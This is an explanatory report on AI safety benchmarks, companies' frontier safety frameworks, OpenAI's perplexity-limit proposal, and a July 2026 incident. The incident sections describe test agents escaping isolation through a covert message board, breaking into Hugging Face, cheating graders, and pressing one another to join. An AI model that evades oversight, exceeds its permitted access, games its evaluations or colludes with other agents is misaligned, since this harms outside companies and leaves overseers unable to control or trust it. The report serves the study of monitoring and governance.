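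MLCommons has a partial safeguard against misleading comparisons between old and new grades. Anyone publishing a grade must give the benchmark's version number and declare results from a withdrawn version obsolete. This protects buyers as long as MLCommons issues a new version whenever it changes the reference.

MLCommons now uses the same grading rule for its official French test and for a practice version in Chinese. The best small models may violate the standard more often in one language than in another, so a Good in French can correspond to a different violation rate than a Good in English.

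MLCommons has also published a draft benchmark, Jailbreak v0.5, that tests how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. It measures how far a system's safety falls under attack, compared with the same system when it isn't under attack. Suppose attacks raise one model's violation rate from 1% to 5% and another's from 10% to 12%. The second model would show a smaller drop in safety, even though it would give more than twice as many violating answers under attack.

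### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety score can also improve because models are becoming more capable, without any particular work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title's word for presenting such gains in general ability as progress on safety. They tested how common the problem was in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
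2. They combined these scores into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones give about 0%, and exactly opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

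| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising more capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
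| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability and the amount of computation used in training.

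How strongly a calibration score correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for being right, and it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another common measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

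An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the cause. But a high correlation does mean that a developer could achieve the improvement by training a larger model, which may also know more about making weapons. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The 33.2% figure for Discrim-Eval is also imprecise because it is based on only 26 models, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to above 60%.

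The study also warns people who derive tests from hazards that they can start from a real hazard and still choose a poor measure of it. Ren and colleagues criticise reasoning from broad risks down to research problems without checking what the resulting benchmarks measure. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was meant partly for experiments in supervising AI systems more capable than people, but its correlation with capability was 77.7%. This is a reason to check the measure, but not to take the pass mark from existing models.

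The study did not include AILuminate, which was released about five months later. AILuminate's prompts most resemble the study's jailbreak tests, on which more capable models tended to do slightly worse. If the same holds for AILuminate, a fall in violation rates would probably reflect work on safety rather than greater capability. That would support the makers' claim that the benchmark rewards improvement.

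Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, cite the finding without retesting it. They also argue that tests of a model's answers do not show how much harm a person could do with the model's help, an objection that applies more directly to AILuminate. They would measure a form of marginal risk by comparing people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as web search.

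### How benchmarks mislead their users

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong decision about a model. They examined 26 benchmarks, listed 57 such failures and 196 ways to reduce them, and created a scoring system called BenchRisk. Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and an assumed likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either number.

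For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it passes. McGregor and colleagues give this failure a severity of 0.8 and judge that its likelihood falls from 1 to 0.3 because MLCommons does not allow official tests on demand. This reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

AILuminate had the highest average, 74 out of 100, followed by ARC-AGI-Private, a private set of abstract puzzles, with 61. TruthfulQA averaged 38. AILuminate scored 86 for how easily users can understand the results but only 51 for how fully the prompts cover the intended use. All 26 benchmarks had a significant weakness in at least one area, and most did badly on longevity, or how long a benchmark stays reliable. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat their work, but developers can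 then train models on those questions.

AILuminate did well on longevity partly because MLCommons keeps the benchmark's official prompts and judges secret. A developer with a copy of the judges could block every answer they would reject, and score perfectly without making the underlying model safer. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the judges, which matters because the benchmark's makers consider the judges the main source of error.

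The high score deserves some caution. AILuminate and BenchRisk share several authors, including McGregor, as the BenchRisk paper discloses. Assessing the precautions is also partly a matter of opinion, and five reviewers who separately assessed another benchmark, BBQ, agreed only moderately. McGregor and colleagues plan to let makers score their own benchmarks without requiring evidence, reasoning that makers know details outsiders cannot see.

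The AILuminate paper shows how this could go wrong. Its appendix includes a questionnaire from an earlier version of the project, where the makers wrote that the judges rarely reject acceptable answers. The main text describes the rate of these false alarms as high.

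## AI companies' capability thresholds

The companies that train the most capable AI models write down capability thresholds, which are abilities that would oblige them to strengthen their safeguards, before their models reach them. They do this in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), thirteen more developers agreed to publish such a framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that twelve companies had published one and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one but not produced it. The European Code now requires its signatories to define risk tiers, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

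### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Meta's framework begins with an outcome the company wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. A threat scenario describes how this could happen. For example, a model might break into the network, then find and steal sensitive data, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge. Meta then names an ability that would make the scenario possible, in this case solving difficult hacking exercises as well as a professional can. Evaluations measure whether a model has that ability. If a model reaches Meta's critical level, only a small number of experts may have access to it.

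OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each danger the company tracks. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

This follows most of the forward chain. The company starts with a harm and arrives at a condition it can check on any model, but it usually skips deciding how much risk is tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that people in established risk management use explicit methods to set that level, whereas AI companies mostly use a capability threshold in its place.

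Risk depends on more than a model's capability. If 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with an attack and its safeguards stop 99% of them, 10 get help. If that help adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of success, the model causes about one additional attack a century. If 10,000 people ask and a newly discovered trick gets 10% of them past the safeguards, the model causes about one additional attack a year, a hundredfold increase in risk with no change in capability. A company could allow for this by tracking conditions outside the model, such as the skill of attackers, but Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies at 10% or less for doing so.

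Some companies put numbers on harm. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company attaches a probability to these figures. xAI's definition is therefore compatible with tolerating a yearly probability of 1 in 10 for an event that kills 100 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, or only 1 in 1,000,000, which amounts to 0.0001.

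The choice of hazards isn't purely forward reasoning either, because the current state of testing affects which ones OpenAI prepares for. The company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It places some dangers that do not yet meet these criteria in separate research categories, for which it is developing evaluations. These categories include nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

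MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, objects to the whole approach of listing scenarios and warning signs in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It argues that any such list will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because a frontier model may do things nobody could have expected. Aircraft engineers can also miss a hazard, as Boeing's did, but they start from decades of accident investigations. AI companies have no comparable record and have done little to compensate. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%.

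### Marks for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their scoring at SaferAI, which Campos founded, and published it in December 2025. Their 65 criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked companies on each criterion from 0% (the company does not mention the matter) to 100%. The criteria fall into four groups, weighted equally in the overall score.

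| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

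The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on every criterion. That company would earn full marks if the best existing practice were the standard, but against criteria taken from other industries it gets little more than half, and only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy in risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

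Marks for setting a risk tolerance were particularly low: 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 13% for xAI and less than 10% for every other company. Meta did best because it lists, for each kind of danger, the outcomes it must prevent. No company scored above 10% for expressing its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on what the tolerance should be. HSE's limits for British workplaces, by contrast, came out of long negotiation with the people affected.

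Companies were no more precise about their safeguards. None scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. So an outsider who learns that a model has crossed a threshold still can't work out how well its safeguards must perform.

The marks measure what companies have written down. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also ignore what it wrote. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a published account of a model and its test results. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of company conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came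 third with 24%.

### How companies have revised their thresholds

Companies can rewrite these frameworks themselves. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded some of these on cyberattack evaluations. In August, xAI published a final framework that left out the draft's thresholds. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

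xAI may have removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them, or because it had concluded that they were poor indicators of danger. The order of events does not establish the reason, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. A record of each change and its reasons would have let outsiders judge between the two explanations.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds harder to interpret when it revised its framework. Under version 2.0, a model would reach the threshold for speeding up AI research by substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which could mean the 2020–2024 rate or a more recent one. If the pace of progress had risen by half since 2024, a model would have to raise it to three times the 2020–2024 rate to double the recent pace, but only to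 twice that rate to meet the version 2.0 example.

OpenAI measures its threshold for self-improvement against its rate of progress in 2024. The company reaches the threshold if, for a sustained period, it achieves a generational improvement, such as the one from its model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If that progress took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold is 4 weeks. OpenAI based this threshold on its own past models rather than on a tolerable amount of harm, but because the baseline is fixed, the company can't loosen the threshold merely by getting faster.

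OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and a revision in April 2025. The revision reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical. It also removed persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI now handles it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. OpenAI attributed the changes to its own testing, advice from outside experts and lessons from the field. It had already published findings for models including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, but its announcement does not link the new levels to any particular model. The beta version also included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues did not find this effort in the framework they scored.

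Anthropic changed what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) required safeguards that made it highly unlikely that realistic attackers could consistently use a model to become much more able to cause a catastrophe than they would be with other available tools. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not provide the required protection.

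Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published a long explanation. In an update to their paper, Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes elsewhere. Explaining a change lets outsiders dispute the reasons, which is an advantage over xAI's approach, but it does not replace the commitment. Even if the definition of the dangerous capability stays the same, a capability threshold offers less protection once the company no longer has to stop when it can't supply the safeguards.

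The companies' executives generally make the final decisions. At OpenAI, leadership can accept the remaining risk after hearing from an internal safety group, but the board can reverse a decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and the board approved changes to the policy.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

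Anthropic's standard compared its models with "other available tools", so it limited marginal risk (the risk a model adds) but not total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this approach generally sensible and adds that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk.

The case for marginal comparison is strongest for harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. Suppose criminals already carry out 1,000 serious attacks a year. A rule against releasing a model while the total exceeds 100 would block every release, even of a model that helps no attackers. The decision should instead depend on how many attacks the model would add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal thresholds for harms of this kind, but not for harms that AI would create, such as a model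 acting outside human control.

It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. If one cause kills 100,000 people a year and another kills 10, a 5% increase means 5,000 more deaths from the first and, on average, half a death from the second.

A company still has to choose a baseline. It might compare a new model with human performance, with the world at some earlier date, with its own previous model or with competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

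The difference grows with every release. In the hypothetical example below, the yearly chance of a major attack was 1% before AI. Each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, and companies may release any model that adds no more than that.

| Models released | Yearly chance of a major attack | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
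| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

All twenty models pass when compared with the latest baseline, although the chance of an attack has tripled. The second model fails when compared with the pre-AI baseline. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach the last row within a year. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

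Comparing a model with competitors' models can hide risk, even when there are only two models. Suppose either of two companies' models would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 1.5%, and an attacker needs only one of them. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other and the chance stays at 1.5%. Each company can therefore accurately report that its own model adds no risk beyond the other's, even though withdrawing both would return the chance to 1%.

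Several frameworks judge a model's risk partly by comparison with other models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a second model with the same ability might not meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little risk. Google DeepMind added a provision on risk relative to competitors in version 3.0 of its framework.

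OpenAI's version has more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would learn that the standard had changed. The judgement about overall risk is a weaker protection if OpenAI counts only the risk it adds to that of the competitor's model, because that addition can look small, as in the two-company example.

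The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable where a model heightens marginal risk rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Stelling and colleagues report that it has also argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This objection is fair, because in the table a company that withheld the twentieth model would lose its product and lower the chance of an attack by only 0.1 points. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company also counts the risks it expects from its competitors, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect recklessness from the others.

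### OpenAI's proposal to limit models by perplexity

A limit that applied to every developer would avoid much of this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one for models not yet built in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants developers to agree not to exceed a certain level of ability, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they can understand and monitor their models better.

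Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage in tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The standard formula, which *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, a set of personal notes, explains term by term, uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

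Here *N* is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is why its published figures are below 1.

Developers use this measure in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. Pachocki argues that later techniques mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He published OpenAI's internal scores for the first time, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with them. The perplexities in the third column are calculated from the scores.

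| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

A limit of this kind has two advantages. A developer can calculate the score during training and stop before completing a model that exceeds the limit. The score may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, which partly answers MIRI's objection to lists of scenarios. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it.

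Perplexity also reflects more efficient training, unlike the European threshold of 10^25 operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making a similar point by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. He was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing development, but thought it much better than computation alone.

### What the score misses

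Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/4. Another splits the same passage into 50 longer tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16. Both assign the whole passage the same probability, because (1/4)^100 = (1/16)^50. But the first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 16. If the industry agreed not to go below 10, only the first model would break the limit, although both predicted the passage equally well.

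Developers could correct for this by dividing the negative log probability by the number of characters. If the passage has 400 characters, the result is about 0.35 per character for both models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for a change of tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI calculated its scores on internal code that it had held out of training. Another company's model might predict that code badly because it has seen less code in OpenAI's style, and so appear less capable than it is. To set a common limit, developers would need a shared set of text that none of them had trained on. They would have to keep it secret, as MLCommons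 does with its prompts, and replace it if it leaked.

The formula's largest omission is reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve more problems. A model might answer 30% of a set of mathematics questions correctly at once and 80% after reasoning at length, with the same perplexity on ordinary text. The formula misses this improvement because it scores how well the model predicts text written by someone else, not the answers the model produces itself. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this weakness.

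As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. He concludes that most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If he is right, a perplexity limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have barely restrained that progress. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and they would have to capture the progress that perplexity misses.

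Equal steps in the score may not represent equal steps in ability either. Text is never fully predictable, so the score has a minimum, which nobody knows. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum. A limit that looked only slightly too loose could therefore permit a large increase in ability.

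Perplexity suits models that predict the next token. A system that generated a whole passage at once and refined it repeatedly might have no directly comparable score. A limit written only in terms of perplexity would then be hard to apply, just as reactor rules written for water-cooled plants are hard to apply to other designs.

### Where the limit would go

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. His condition for going past it is a concrete advance in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of bad behaviour. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's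 *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November, in a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The post proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether developers can monitor the model. This makes the requirement more specific but doesn't set a number. A score for predicting OpenAI's code also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people in intelligence, so the company would need another measure for that limit.

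Developers would have to choose the first number largely by looking at existing models. They know which abilities appeared at 0.91 and 0.76, and can guess from that what might appear at 0.70. Pachocki admits that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would emerge at which scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted this. The published scores do not link perplexity to a probability of harm. A limit of 0.70 would be a cautious guess based on past models, though it may still be better than no limit.

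The proposal's urgency depends on Pachocki's forecast that AI-driven research could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. He also expects models to get better at detecting when they are being tested, which would make other evaluations less reliable. If he is right, a measure that developers can read directly from training would become more useful, despite its faults.

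Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and said perplexity was a natural measure to track and set limits on. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. He wants every leading developer to publish its scores, and thinks it is useful to compare models within one company's family even before anyone can compare companies.

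Early news reports mentioned no other developer that had agreed to the limit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and complains that it did not name a specific alternative measure. Anthropic's preference is reasonable given how much perplexity misses, but capability evaluations require someone to know which abilities to test for before those abilities appear. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

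## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the rules written after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a program in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. The tests were meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI's own criteria applied mostly at release.

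### From a test to an intrusion

The first sign of trouble came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. Over the following weeks they turned the service into a message board and found unauthorised routes to the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

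The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it by 8 July and restarted the evaluations. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Agents had a new one running by 8 July.

From 10 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They had already broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face the next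 day, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

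### Why the agents went so far

The evaluation, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. It has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible, and some that spent more effort on reasoning took greater risks.

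Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Some had read online that the grader would also check how an agent found the answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores. METR likewise concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys.

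OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed. During one run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the run sometimes rewarded them for results they got that way. Unauthorised communication also increased during training. OpenAI believes agents carried it over from exercises meant to teach them to work together. Some agents that found the board refused to take part. At least one that had hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to.

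A capability threshold would not detect most of this, because these were tendencies and the threshold measures what a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. That reduction may still not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 1 agent in 100 would break out without it, 1,200 independent agents would produce about 12 escapes. A hundredfold reduction, to 1 in 10,000, would still leave an 11% chance of at least one escape, and one agent can pass its discovery to the rest.

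### The written rules in July

The main written rule was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, where they applied "irrespective of deployment plans". Below that level, safeguards could wait until deployment, so the framework never required them for a model that OpenAI did not plan to deploy. OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level for cybersecurity by July 2026. On 7 August, it decided that its forthcoming model Astra might be at that level.

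A threshold based on measured capability also cannot protect anyone during the measurement, unless the company assumes beforehand that the model might be over the threshold. This difficulty applies here because OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers externally deployed models. It also covers internal deployment "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. The July agents evaded oversight, but testing a research prototype is not clearly deployment. The EU AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the market, and were not yet enforceable.

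*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued more broadly that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Its definition of development includes training and fine-tuning (further training for particular behaviour) but doesn't mention evaluation.

The focus on release explains why no published rule required OpenAI to monitor these tests, which is only part of the gap. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning during many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during the July evaluations. OpenAI (2026) explained at the time that it had deliberately left deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full ability at cyberattacks. That is a good reason to turn off filters that block dangerous actions, since a refusal shows little about a model's skill. The same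 reason doesn't apply to a monitor, which can run without lowering a model's score.

The framework's focus on release doesn't explain what happened between May and July. OpenAI had an incident response plan and had forbidden these agents to use the internet, but some of its staff knew the agents were using it anyway. The framework didn't prevent the staff on call from ending the evaluation on 27 June. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A rule for evaluations would have extended the framework beyond release, but OpenAI also needed to state clearly who must stop a run, and when.

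### Monitoring rules and a second escape

OpenAI's changes in August addressed both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had rated the June alert that seriously, this rule would have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the intrusion. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

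The cut-off is based on Sol, a released product and one of the two models in the incident. A slightly weaker model might behave the same way. OpenAI has not linked the cut-off to any estimate of harm.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed its records of the July activity. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test probably overstates the monitor's performance, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

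A new escape on 20 September was a fairer test of the safeguards strengthened since July. A model in training reached the internet through a different weakness. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, adds that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Monitoring had improved considerably since July, but the stronger isolation had not prevented an escape.

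### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed rules for deciding whether training should go ahead. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats the safety case as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability.

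*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure for a training run. The team responsible for the run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

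Most of the guidelines correspond to something that went wrong in July.

| Requirement | Closest event or finding in the incident |
|---|---|
| A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Staff examined an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue |
| The company attacks its own test environment, and every service a model can reach, to find gaps | Agents escaped through a service that they were allowed to use |
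| Agents and people check training tasks for faults that reward cheating | Training had rewarded some agents for cheating |
| The company tracks whether models recognise that they are in a test | Agents reasoned about how the grader would mark them |
| The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its part |
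| A colleague writes a dissent report, and each senior reviewer has a veto | None in particular |

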